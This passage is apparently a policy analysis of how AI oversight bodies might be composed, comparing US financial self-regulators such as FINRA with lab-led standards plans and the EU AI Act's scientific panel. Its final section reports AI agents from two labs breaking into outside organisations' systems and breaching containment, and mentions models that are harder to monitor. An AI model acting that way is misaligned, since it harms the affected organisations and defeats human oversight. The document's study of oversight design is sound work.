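Court review was the only protection that reversed anything, but Murphy ruled after the new vaccine committee had held all three of its disputed votes. Courts may also find it harder to undo the influence of an ordinary AI panel. Murphy could suspend the vaccine committee's votes because they had legal effects. If an unbalanced AI panel published a reassuring report, a court could forbid officials to rely on it, but ministers and the public would already have read it.

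The Federal Advisory Committee Act may not cover panels whose advice has legal effects. During the vaccine case, Murphy asked whether the Supreme Court's decision had taken the committee outside the Act, according to the *Defendants' Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026). The medical groups replied that the committee was still mainly advisory, because its recommendations affected insurance only after the CDC director adopted them. If Congress gave an AI panel's findings automatic legal force, it would have to state explicitly that the Act's balance requirement still applied.

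A successful lawsuit still left the country without a working vaccine committee, which matters little to an official who doesn't want its advice. The committee's rules let members stay for up to 180 days after their terms end if no successor has taken office, but this did not help members Kennedy had dismissed. A law creating an AI panel could also keep dismissed members in their seats until properly selected successors were ready to replace them.

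## Financial boards with reserved industry seats, and the plan to copy them for AI

Kennedy and Pruitt could remake their panels partly because no law fixed how many seats each group held. Several US financial bodies have more exact rules that limit the industry's share of seats or determine who elects whom. In 2026 the US Treasury and three frontier developers worked on plans to copy one of these bodies, the brokers' regulator FINRA, for AI.

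The four bodies below do more than advise. Three write binding rules, and the fourth, a Reserve Bank, is part of the central bank. FINRA and the municipal securities board are self-regulatory organisations, which set rules for the industry that runs or funds them, usually under a public regulator. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees both of them and the audit board.

| Body | Seats | Who fills them |
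|---|---|---|
| Each of the 12 Federal Reserve Banks | Three for banks (class A), six for the public (classes B and C) | Member banks elect classes A and B; the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors appoints class C |
| Municipal Securities Rulemaking Board | Eight public, seven industry | The sitting board elects new members |
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | Five full-time, of whom exactly two are or have been certified accountants | The SEC |
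| FINRA | 12 public, 10 industry | Member firms elect seven of the industry governors; the board appoints the rest |

### Reserve Bank directors whom the banks elect

The Reserve Banks supervise many of the commercial banks in their regions. Their directors take no part in supervision, but they oversee the budget and help choose the Reserve Bank's president. Class A directors represent the member banks and are usually bankers. Class B and class C directors represent the public and may not work for a bank, and class C directors may not own bank shares either. The member banks elect six of the nine directors, including the three in class B, who represent the public.

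The best-known conflict involved a public seat. In 2008 Stephen Friedman chaired the board of the New York Reserve Bank as a class C director while he sat on the board of Goldman Sachs and owned its shares. The rules allowed this because Goldman was then a securities firm that the Federal Reserve did not supervise. In September, Goldman became a bank holding company, which the Federal Reserve does supervise, and Friedman no longer qualified for his seat. The New York bank asked the Board of Governors for a waiver. In December, while the request was pending, Friedman bought another 37,300 Goldman shares. The Board granted the waiver in January 2009. Friedman resigned that May, days after the *Wall Street Journal* reported on his holdings, and denied doing anything improper.

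Friedman complied with the seat formula when he joined, but his company later changed its legal status, and nobody made him choose between the seat and the shares. Something similar could easily happen on an AI panel if a member's start-up began training large models, or if a lab bought a company the member had invested in. Checking eligibility only at appointment would miss both changes.

The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, ended class A directors' vote on Reserve Bank presidents. The banks kept some indirect influence because they still elect the class B directors, who vote on the president. The Act also required a review by GAO, which in 2011 identified at least 18 current and former directors with ties to institutions that had borrowed from the Federal Reserve's emergency programmes. GAO did not find that directors had made the lending decisions, but it warned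 that their ties to financial firms put the Federal Reserve's reputation at risk and recommended that the Reserve Banks publish more about how they handle conflicts of interest.

Until the day Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its chief executive was a class A director of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which supervised the bank. There is no good evidence that his seat made the supervisors more lenient, and the arrangement was entirely legal, but it was hard to explain to people who had lost money.

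Investors seem to think a board seat is valuable to a bank. Economists can test this with an event study, which compares a share price's movement around a piece of news with the movement expected from the wider market that day. Renée Adams found in *Good News for Some Banks* that bank shares tended to rise on news that one of the bank's executives would join a Reserve Bank board. A related study, *The Value of Connections in Turbulent Times* (2016) by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, examined the news in November 2008 that Timothy Geithner, then president of the New York Reserve Bank, would become treasury secretary. Shares in financial firms with earlier connections to him rose about 6% more than expected by the end of the first full trading day, and about 12% more after ten trading days.

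Neither result proves favouritism. Investors may have taken an executive's election as a sign that the bank was healthy, and they may have been wrong about what connections would bring. Acemoglu and colleagues also stress that officials had unusual discretion in a crisis. Still, investors were betting their own money that access mattered, even though the directors were excluded from supervision. A lab might value a seat on an AI panel for similar reasons, even without a vote.

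### Who counts as a member of the public

The Municipal Securities Rulemaking Board writes rules for firms that deal in the bonds of US states and cities. Congress set it up in 1975 with ten seats for the industry, split evenly between securities firms and banks that deal in bonds, and five for the public. The Dodd-Frank Act later gave the public a majority and required the board to protect the cities that issue bonds as well as the investors who buy them.

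The next dispute was over who could fill the public seats. A former bond dealer could take one after two years away from the industry, and senators from both parties objected that this made some public members hard to tell from industry ones. In 2020 the board lengthened the cooling-off period to five years and cut its membership from 21 to 15. Five years is long enough to end most deferred pay and make a quick return to the old firm unlikely. It does much less to prevent cultural capture, since someone who has spent a career selling bonds will probably still see the market as a dealer does. The board also elects its own successors, so industry members help choose the public members, who are supposed to outnumber them.

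If an AI panel copied the five-year period, its public members would have no recent experience inside the labs. A researcher who left a lab in December 2021, for example, would have left before ChatGPT existed and would have no inside knowledge of how companies build or test current models. That person could still be a good public member, but the panel would have to get recent technical knowledge elsewhere.

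### An audit board with few accountants

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Until then the accounting profession had largely policed itself. The board inspects the firms that audit companies listed on US stock markets, sets auditing standards and can punish violations. Its members work full time and may not receive payments from an accounting firm, apart from fixed retirement benefits. Two of the members are accountants, and if one of them is the chair, he or she must not have practised in the five years before appointment.

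This formula is much stricter than the bond board's, and it kept the large audit firms off the board, but KPMG still got inspection plans from the board's employees. In 2015 KPMG, which had been doing poorly in inspections, hired a member of the board's inspection staff, who brought a confidential list of the KPMG audits that inspectors planned to examine. Over the next two years, another employee of the board, who was hoping for a job at KPMG, leaked further plans through a former colleague there. KPMG staff used the information to recheck the chosen audits before the inspectors arrived.

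The scheme came to light in early 2017 after someone inside KPMG reported it. The firm dismissed six people, including the head of its US audit practice, and in 2019 paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over the leak and over cheating on internal training tests. The board's seat formula could not have prevented this, because the people involved were staff who moved between the regulator and the firm through ordinary job changes. Inspectors need to understand audits, but the firms employ most people with that knowledge and can offer inspectors better-paid jobs.

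In December 2017 the SEC replaced all five board members. Some of their terms had already run out, so the leak was not the only possible reason. In 2021, under a new administration, the SEC removed the chair and invited applications for every seat, and in July 2025 the next chair left at the request of the SEC's new head. The limit on accountants protected the board from the firms but not from the officials who appoint it. The vaccine and environmental panels have the same weakness. Jay Clayton, the SEC chairman in 2017, is now director of national intelligence and is helping to lead the White House's AI task force.

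### FINRA's public and industry governors

FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms. It reports having more than 3,200 member firms and 630,000 registered people. Firms must belong to it to do business with the public, and their fees fund it. The SEC approves its rules and can change them, and a firm can appeal a penalty to the SEC and then to a federal court.

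FINRA's industry governors must have a current or recent association with a member firm, and its public governors must have no material business relationship with one (Thomas 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*). Firms vote by size class to elect seven of the ten industry governors: three from small firms, one from mid-sized firms and three from large firms. The classes date from 2007, when FINRA's predecessor merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. Until then, each firm had one vote in board elections, and some small firms opposed the change because it ended the advantage they had from outnumbering larger firms.

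The public majority is narrow. If the ten industry governors vote together, they need only two of the 12 public governors to win. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), a paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, describes concerns about "composition drift", in which public members develop their own conflicts of interest and the board gradually turns away from public priorities. Counting the seats would not reveal this, because the number of public seats stays the same.

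FINRA's record is mixed. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, found that about 7% of US financial advisers had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of these found another in the industry within a year. This suggests the sanctions for misconduct were often mild, although the study does not show whether a government agency would have been tougher. The study was possible only because FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary histories, which many public regulators do not do.

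According to the Cato Institute, experience with FINRA's predecessor and the exchanges showed that self-regulation fell short of what was needed. Congress responded in 1975 by giving the SEC wider power to approve, change and add to these organizations' rules. The body that AI companies want to copy therefore developed under steadily increasing government control over decades.

### From a federal regulator to a private one

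The idea of an AI equivalent advanced quickly in the summer of 2026. In June the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led the company to disable its Fable 5 model temporarily, and pressed OpenAI to make changes before releasing a model. Both companies objected. That month Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal oversight, and Google's used the FINRA structure, according to Thomas. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a standards body that would review models for up to 30 days before release. Review would be voluntary at first and later required for sale in the United States.

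Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. In Claims Journal's version of the story, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), the regulator would report to the SEC, and both AI companies and Wall Street firms would have a larger part in setting safety standards. Its funding was unclear. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, says the Treasury's body would report to a Treasury official instead. The plan was never public, so the two accounts may describe different drafts.

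The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three labs had also begun talks with one another before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body modelled on FINRA, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

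By the end of the month, the three companies were going ahead with the plan on their own, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, explains that the labs had wanted federal supervision, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. The body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and had not said how it would enforce anything.

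The White House then endorsed such efforts without supervising them. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI) signed an accord on AI safety. In *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), Vinh Nguyen points to a passage that many people had overlooked, which encourages the companies to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". Nguyen expected the task force to implicitly approve a self-regulatory organisation formed by the six, offer it voluntary guidance and consider later whether it needed legal backing. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), Wheeler objects that the accord lets the companies decide how far their own oversight should go.

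Thomas lists three features that make a supervised self-regulator work: mandatory membership, industry funding and a public agency that can direct or veto what it does. The labs' plan, as reported in September, had no such agency and, without a law behind it, could not require anyone to join. A company that disliked a standard could leave, whereas a brokerage firm cannot leave its self-regulator and stay in business.

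### Who would sit on the board

For all the comparisons with FINRA, the official and corporate plans had little to say about seats.

| Version | Who would fill the board | Public supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's essay, July | Independent technical experts; no published method for choosing them | Federal government |
| Treasury proposal, July | Not reported | SEC or a Treasury official; accounts differ |
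| The three labs' body, September | Not reported; a working group had considered well-known figures for chief executive | None |
| White House accord, September | No board; the companies meet among themselves | None for the joint standards |
| Thomas | Independent majority of two or three seats; member companies elect the rest | A new regulator built from the government's AI standards centre |
| Gadinis | Full-time members without company ties | Regulators with a veto over seats only |

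The labs already have one joint organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded in 2023. Its *Our mission* describes an operating board made up only of representatives of member companies. That would be a poor model for a body that certifies its own members' auditors, though it may be fine for a group that shares safety research.

Thomas offers the most complete alternative, in which member companies would elect the industry governors instead of each holding a seat, so that no single firm could push through rules that hurt its rivals. The board would mostly approve rules and settle disputes, while expert staff would do the drafting and testing. Board members would therefore need judgement and the courage to challenge companies more than scientific distinction. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

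Thomas's method for choosing independent governors is less convincing. A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose candidates, but each would need the approval of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independent ones. He wants this so that companies respect the people who judge them. But if the board had seven independent governors and five from industry, any three of the five could block a candidate, so Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could do so together if each had one of its people elected. A critic of the labs might never be appointed, even with an excellent record. The independent governors would have the same veto over their own successors, which would at least prevent the companies from installing an ally. Still, the likely result is a board of people nobody strongly objects to. Thomas's plan also has no procedure for breaking a deadlock,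 unlike Germany's wage law.

Elections are also less useful when there are very few voters. Among 3,200 brokerage firms, a governor needs support from many companies with different interests. If six companies elect five governors, nearly every company can expect its own person on the board, which is close to the one-seat-per-firm system that Thomas wants to avoid. He would extend membership to any developer with a model trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, but only a handful of models on the market meet that threshold.

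Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, takes his model from accounting instead of brokerage. In 1973 the accounting profession set up an international committee to write standards for company accounts, and for a quarter of a century it was, in his words, "a club". The SEC refused to recognise its standards until the committee changed. In 2001 a new board replaced it. The board's members gave up their ties to firms and took salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of securities regulators gained a veto over appointments. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards. Gadinis proposes that a similar board write requirements for AI labs and that independent auditors check whether each lab has met them.

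This design is attractive because it separates the people who write the standards from the companies and gives governments only a veto over appointments. (In accounting the veto is indirect, because regulators approve the foundation's trustees, who then appoint the board.) But such boards still face political pressure, and in two cases they changed their rules without anyone having to replace a member. In October 2008 the international board let banks reclassify some assets to avoid showing losses, and skipped its usual consultation because European governments were demanding the change. In April 2009 its American counterpart eased its own rules weeks after members of Congress berated its chairman at a hearing.

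Accountants have centuries of practice in checking whether a company's books are accurate, but Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out that the science of assessing frontier models is unsettled, and that a test result may stop being valid when a company updates its model. An AI auditor could confirm that a lab had followed its procedure without learning whether the model was safe.

### What supporters expect from it

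The most common argument for the plan is speed. Frontier AI "moves on a different clock" from federal rulemaking, according to Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), and a body staffed by insiders could revise a testing standard in the time an agency takes to publish a proposal. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog as *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier adds that the government has less expertise than the labs, and that other countries may accept an independent body's findings more readily than a US agency's. He considers the case for delegating authority to private experts serious but incomplete, because audited self-regulation has failed repeatedly and faces constitutional barriers.

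Thomas estimates the salary of a high-quality AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, more than Congress will let a civil servant earn. Industry money could cover such salaries, and he would raise it through a levy on providers of computing power so that the body did not depend on payments from the handful of companies it judged. Staff seconded from the labs would help draft rules and keep the body's knowledge current.

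Supporters also think companies would have reasons to take the work seriously. Thomas notes that each rule burdens some developers more than others, so some company will usually want to see it enforced against a rival. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law review article, likewise argues that credible self-regulation can be economically rational for frontier developers, though it identifies antitrust law as the main limit on what they can do together. Competitors might agree on when to release products to protect the public or to limit competition.

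These are good arguments for paying experts well and letting them work quickly, but weaker ones for giving companies seats on the board. Fees on listed companies and brokers fund the audit board, which has paid its members more than half a million dollars a year and reserves no seats for audit firms. Thomas concedes that Congress could give an ordinary regulator the same freedoms, but replies that in practice it gives them to self-regulators. The audit board is a partial counterexample, since it is legally a private non-profit corporation working under the SEC, but the industry doesn't run it.

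The KPMG leak is a reason to be especially careful with secondments. An engineer who spends a year drafting tests at the standards body and then returns to a lab will know what the tests look for. With only a few labs hiring, and salaries near $1 million, the pull of industry jobs would be at least as strong as it was for audit inspectors. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy want conflict rules and stable careers that would make evaluation a profession rather than a stop on the way to a job at a frontier company.

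Another attraction is independence from the president. The Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* let presidents dismiss the heads of nearly all independent agencies at will, as Thomas and Gadinis both stress, and a private board could be harder to purge. But a private body's rules are legally binding only if a public agency approves them, so a supervised board would still have to satisfy officials whom the president can fire. The labs' unsupervised version avoids this problem because it has no binding rules.

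### Six companies judging themselves

In the October paper, Nguyen argues that FINRA's legitimacy rests partly on having thousands of members and public-interest directors who can resist capture by a few large firms, whereas an AI body would start with six companies. He expects that those companies, left alone, would measure three things: whether AI can develop itself, how dangerous its cyber, biological and chemical abilities are, and how controllable it is. Those are important, but national security officials would also ask whether a model can produce classified insights, and civil society groups would ask about leaks of personal data or harm to children. Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees worried about this kind of agenda-setting, which in this case would be built into a standard.

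His remedy is an extra category of members, including banks and healthcare companies that use frontier models, government laboratories and public-interest groups. They would advise on standards, and if the companies ignored them, they could complain publicly or go to an official chosen by the task force. Outsiders would have a voice and a record of their requests, but no vote. The three-author paper from July went further in one respect, calling for reserved seats for allied governments and public-interest organisations.

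That earlier paper also doubts that seats could solve the problem. It compares a self-funded AI evaluator to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 crisis, which took fees from the banks whose bonds they rated. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would therefore divide the work among different bodies. Only money from outside the industry would fund the work of defining "safe" and "tested". AI companies could fund shared testing equipment, and research institutes and non-profits would run the evaluations. Labs would have to commit both money and access to their models, including unreleased ones, for several years, so that they could not withdraw either after a bad result. This is close to the European approach to workplace chemicals, but it adds a right to see the evidence, which the chemical rules of the 1970s lacked.

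The Straits Times reported a different complaint from a smaller competitor. The chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted the need for guardrails but objected to who would write them. His company has an interest in the matter, but so do the companies he was criticising. Google could easily absorb a testing rule that cost each developer $50 million, while the same rule might bankrupt a start-up. Stigler described this outcome, and a board elected by the largest developers would have the opportunity to bring it about. But if small developers could join cheaply and vote equally, they might use their numbers to keep the standards low.

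Writing for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, Steele (2026) accepts in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* that a self-regulatory body could be one part of AI regulation, but never the whole of it. He also warns against locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors. His colleague Elizabeth Wilkins goes further in *Fear Itself* (2026), calling for public power, with workers and civil society involved. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, takes a position similar to Steele's. It argues that the labs' expertise should inform the rules, but that those who may benefit from weak oversight should not write them, and that the government should have the final say.

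The financial record supports Steele on this point. None of the four seat formulas worked on its own. Congress or the SEC had to take away the bankers' vote on Reserve Bank presidents, give the public a majority on the bond board, replace the accounting profession's own oversight and approve brokers' rules. The labs' body would have no one to step in like this unless Congress created a supervisor.

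The companies' own body could still be useful. Common tests and a shared format for incident reports would make companies easier to compare, and a voluntary standard may well be better than waiting for a law that never passes. But public advisory panels risk becoming dependent on it. If that body defines the tests, certifies the auditors and collects the incident reports, even a government panel with no lab employees could end up judging the labs almost entirely on evidence the labs had arranged.

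## The EU's scientific panel and advisory forum on AI

The European Union has set up a panel with no lab employees and given it a legal way to obtain evidence that the labs have not published. Under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, a scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises on general-purpose models. A separate advisory forum of 174 members includes companies, civil society groups and academics. Both advise the European Commission, the EU's executive, whose AI Office gained full powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models in August 2026. Like the EU's two-stage procedure for workplace chemicals, this arrangement separates scientific judgement from debate among interest groups, but the forum has no formal role in responding to the panel's findings.

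### How the Commission picks the experts

The Commission appoints the panel after an open call, and no outside organisation has a right to nominate anyone. The detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) require the Commission to select people for their expertise, their independence from AI providers, their impartiality and their ability to do the work carefully. In its *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025), the European Commission asked for a doctorate or equivalent experience, and proven expertise in at least one of eight areas, ranging from cyberattacks to the measurement of computing power. Members serve in a personal capacity.

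The Regulation also sets nationality quotas. Each EU country, plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, should have between one and three members if it has suitable applicants. Nationals of these countries must fill at least four-fifths of the 60 seats, which leaves at most 12 for everyone else. The European Commission's list of members shows 11 from elsewhere: two each from the United States, Britain and Canada, and one each from Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine. All 27 EU countries have at least one member, and seven have the maximum of three.

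The quotas are based on members' nationality rather than where they work. The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is Irish, another member is Italian and a third is Spanish, but according to the University of Cambridge all three belong to the same research centre there, and two more members used to. Ten of the 60 members belong to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers (ELLIS, 2026). A limit on members per country therefore does little to prevent a shared outlook, which can develop in a research community as easily as in an industry.

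Members serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. All the terms end together in mid-2028, when the Commission could replace the whole panel without dismissing anyone. During a term, it can dismiss members only on certain grounds. The Regulation covers members who no longer meet the rules on independence or confidentiality, and the call for applications adds those who can no longer contribute effectively. Replacements should normally come from a reserve list of qualified applicants from the original call. A commissioner who wanted to replace the whole panel mid-term, as Kennedy did with the US vaccine committee, would need a ground for each dismissal and would then have to choose mostly from people who had already passed the selection.

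The panel recommends its chair and vice-chair by majority vote, and the Commission appoints them. The AI Office and the Commission's research centre run the secretariat, which manages conflicts of interest and must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, forbids members to take instructions from anyone, but the AI Office, which they advise, also decides whether their interests are a problem. The office has an obvious reason to keep out people close to the labs, but less reason to protect a member who thinks it is too timid.

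### What Article 10(2) leaves open

Article 10(2) of the Regulation, the central rule on independence, bars experts during their term from being employed by an AI provider or having a contractual relationship with one, "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". The rule covers providers of AI systems as well as of general-purpose models, so it applies to many more companies than the frontier developers.

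The call for applications omits the Regulation's qualifier and excludes anyone who has a job at a provider or a contract with one. Taken literally, that would exclude a professor who pays for a chatbot subscription, which is a contract, and could exclude the staff of a university that releases its own model. The qualifier avoids these absurd results, but in practice the AI Office must then decide which contracts matter.

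The qualifier could also catch some people who have left a lab. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and a former employee still bound by such an agreement would have a contract that plainly could affect independence. Article 10(2) does not otherwise cover past jobs. It sets no cooling-off period, and the panel includes at least two former OpenAI employees, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton. Their experience is much of what a panel without current insiders needs. The US bond board's five-year wait would have excluded both when the panel was formed.

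The EU relies on disclosure for most other ties. Members must declare anything that could reasonably appear to compromise them, including their close family's circumstances, and the Commission publishes the declarations. The table compares the ban with the declaration form's questions on jobs, research support and investments.

| Tie | Does Article 10(2) bar it? | What the form asks for |
|---|---|---|
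| Current job at a provider | Yes, if it could affect independence | Jobs in the past five years |
| Past job at a provider | No | Jobs in the past five years |
| Member's own consultancy or testing contract | Yes, if current and it could affect independence | Consultancies in the past five years |
| Shares in a provider | Not mentioned | Current holdings above a minimum amount |
| Research grant from a provider | Only if it gives the member a contract that could affect independence | Support in the past five years to the member or the member's institution |
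| Grant from a charity whose donor has invested in a lab | No | The grant, if the charity has an interest in the field |
| Employer tests models for a lab | Not if only the employer is party to the contract | Free access or other support to the member's institution |

Shares are the most surprising omission from the ban. An engineer who left a lab with a large shareholding might have far more at stake than a colleague with a small consultancy contract, yet only the consultant clearly falls under Article 10(2). The Commission could still reject the shareholder under the Act's general requirement of independence from providers and the Regulation's requirement of impartiality, but it would have to rely on judgement because the Regulation sets no limit on shareholdings.

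Charitable money is harder to trace. Jaan Tallinn, for example, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and is also a major donor to research on AI risk. A researcher funded by such a donor should name the organisation that paid the grant, but readers would have to find out separately what the donor owns. It is also unclear whether the grant would bias the researcher for or against Anthropic. The donor may gain if Anthropic prospers, but he gives the money because he worries about what companies like Anthropic are building.

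The ban also does not cover people whose employers campaign on AI. One member, Mantas Mazeika, is a research scientist at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS, *Mantas Mazeika Appointed to the EU AI Act Scientific Panel*, 2026), which does technical research and argues publicly for stronger safeguards. A lab that received an unfavourable opinion would point to his employer's advocacy, though that advocacy is no reason to think he judges evidence badly.

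The question about research support on the published forms covers money or help given to "the research entity to which you belong". A professor of law might have to answer yes because the computer scientists at the same university received free computing time. A tally of yes answers would treat that professor the same as someone whose whole laboratory depends on one company. A fair count would separate personal income, shares, support for a member's own research and support for the wider institution, and record the date and source of each.

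### Scientists, evaluators and the companies they study

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) wanted a stricter approach. It told the Commission in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) that AI companies had invested heavily in academia to influence regulators indirectly, and that the panel could stay impartial only by avoiding conflicts of interest altogether. Two months later, its *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) praised the draft rules for making the absence of conflicts a selection criterion. The final rules differed significantly from the draft on conflicts of interest, internal procedures and transparency, according to the regulatory news service MLex.

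*Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, an article in Tech Policy Press, took the opposite view. It argued that the best people in the field often have some link with industry, through research grants, policy work or contracts for red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). It said these links need not matter if enough members have none and the panel is impartial as a group. The article also asked for members in their twenties and thirties who work on frontier AI, and warned against "a panel of retirees".

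The disagreement matters most for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Their staff come closer than almost anyone else outside the labs to knowing what the labs know. At least two members have worked at such organisations. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, and Hjalmar Wijk has worked at METR. Both groups have tested leading labs' models before release.

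An evaluator can depend on a lab for money or for access to its models. Some evaluators charge labs for their work. METR has said that it takes no payment from labs for its evaluations, but it has accepted free access and computing credits, and access can be as valuable as money. A lab that dislikes a report can send its next model to another evaluator. Labs may also set confidentiality terms that could prevent an evaluator from telling the panel about something worrying it has seen.

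Evaluators also have reasons not to favour the labs. A lab that wants to reassure customers and regulators gains little from an evaluator known for mild reports. Evaluation groups also benefit when governments demand more testing, and the panel helps to develop the methods for it. A member whose employer sells a particular test might favour making that test standard, which would be a conflict of interest but would do little to help the labs. Researchers have measured how US drug advisers with ties to companies voted, but nobody has comparable evidence on AI evaluators, so it would be a mistake to assume that they favour the companies that give them access.

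Requiring the panel to be impartial as a group is reasonable when all 60 members vote, but groups of three do much of its work, with a rapporteur leading each task and two others contributing. One person with a stake in the result can have a lot of influence in a group that small. The Commission must consider possible conflicts when it assigns tasks, and with 60 experts to choose from, it can easily keep evaluators off tasks involving labs that their employers test. This seems better than barring evaluators from the panel altogether, provided that members declare their employers' clients as well as their own.

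The Act also offers a way to reduce evaluators' dependence on labs for access. The Commission can appoint independent experts, including panel members, to evaluate a model on its behalf. The lab would then be legally required to give them access and could not withdraw it because of a bad result. The Commission must check whether such an appointment would compromise an expert's existing work for the panel and, if so, reassign that work to someone else.

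### Alerts and information requests

The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office that a general-purpose model may pose a systemic risk. Members can start work on an alert without being asked. A simple majority of the whole panel must approve it, or 31 votes when all 60 seats are filled. The Regulation makes no allowance for recusals, so withdrawing because of a conflict has the same effect as voting against. If ten members with ties to a lab withdrew, an alert about that lab would need 31 votes from the remaining 50.

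The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide what to do. It can demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model, require the developer to act, or close the alert. The Regulation does not require the Office to tell the panel why it closed an alert. The Regulation requires the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, apart from confidential material, but does not explicitly include alerts in this requirement.

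To see what a lab has not published, the panel has to go through the Commission:

1. A rapporteur whom the secretariat has appointed writes a request. It must show that the task is impossible without the information and that it asks for no more than the task needs.
2. At least a third of the members, or 20 out of 60, authorise the rapporteur to send it.
3. The AI Office decides within two weeks whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. It must give reasons if it refuses.
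4. If it agrees, it may prepare a formal demand, which the Commission sends to the developer.
5. The rapporteur and contributors see the reply for a limited time, after promising to use it only for the stated purpose. The AI Office can still deny them access if it foresees a risk to security or confidentiality.

This procedure is much better than that of the American chemical limits committee, which had to accept whatever companies sent, but it has weak points. The documents go to three people, so most of those voting on an alert would have to trust their colleagues' account of evidence they had not seen. Members working on their own initiative seem to need the Commission to appoint a rapporteur before they can ask for documents. The Regulation guarantees payment only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so an expert who spends weeks preparing an unrequested alert may not be paid.

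Some of these limits are reasonable. A leak of model weights or attack methods could be dangerous, and a secret is harder to keep among 60 people than among three. The requirement for 20 signatures also stops one member from using the panel to pursue a grievance against a company. But the AI Office controls so many of the steps that the panel's independence depends on the Office. The panel would be in a stronger position if it could appeal against a refusal, perhaps to the AI Board of member states. At present the Office only informs the Board of its decisions on requests.

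The panel can also question companies without employing their staff. If at least three members ask, the chair may have the secretariat arrange a hearing with outside groups, and the secretariat must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded. Lab engineers can openly explain their methods there and other experts can challenge them, but the engineers do not help write the opinion that follows.

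The AI Office has some in-house expertise for judging what the panel sends it. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, replying to a member of the European Parliament who had asked whether the EU could enforce its rules on advanced models. She said the Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds.

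### From late appointment to the October meeting

The panel was appointed too late to do most of the first job the Commission planned for it. The Act's rules on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission could fully enforce them. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts in the meantime. Applications closed in September 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, but the Commission did not announce the members until 1 June 2026, so there was no panel to raise alerts for ten of the 12 months.

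The panel's first real test came in the autumn, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside organisations' systems. On 9 October Virkkunen took part in a special meeting of the panel on loss of control, whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and recursive self-improvement. Members then contributed questions to the information requests that the AI Office sent the two companies. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Office asked about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what each company had since changed in its risk assessment, safety and security. The Commission also wanted to know about reports that new models are technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

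It is encouraging that, within weeks of the incidents becoming a political issue, outside experts helped decide what the labs had to answer. But the questions went into the Commission's own requests. The Regulation's access rules cover information that the Commission obtains at the panel's request, and they do not clearly entitle members to read replies to other requests. The panel can compare the two companies' accounts only if the AI Office passes on the replies.

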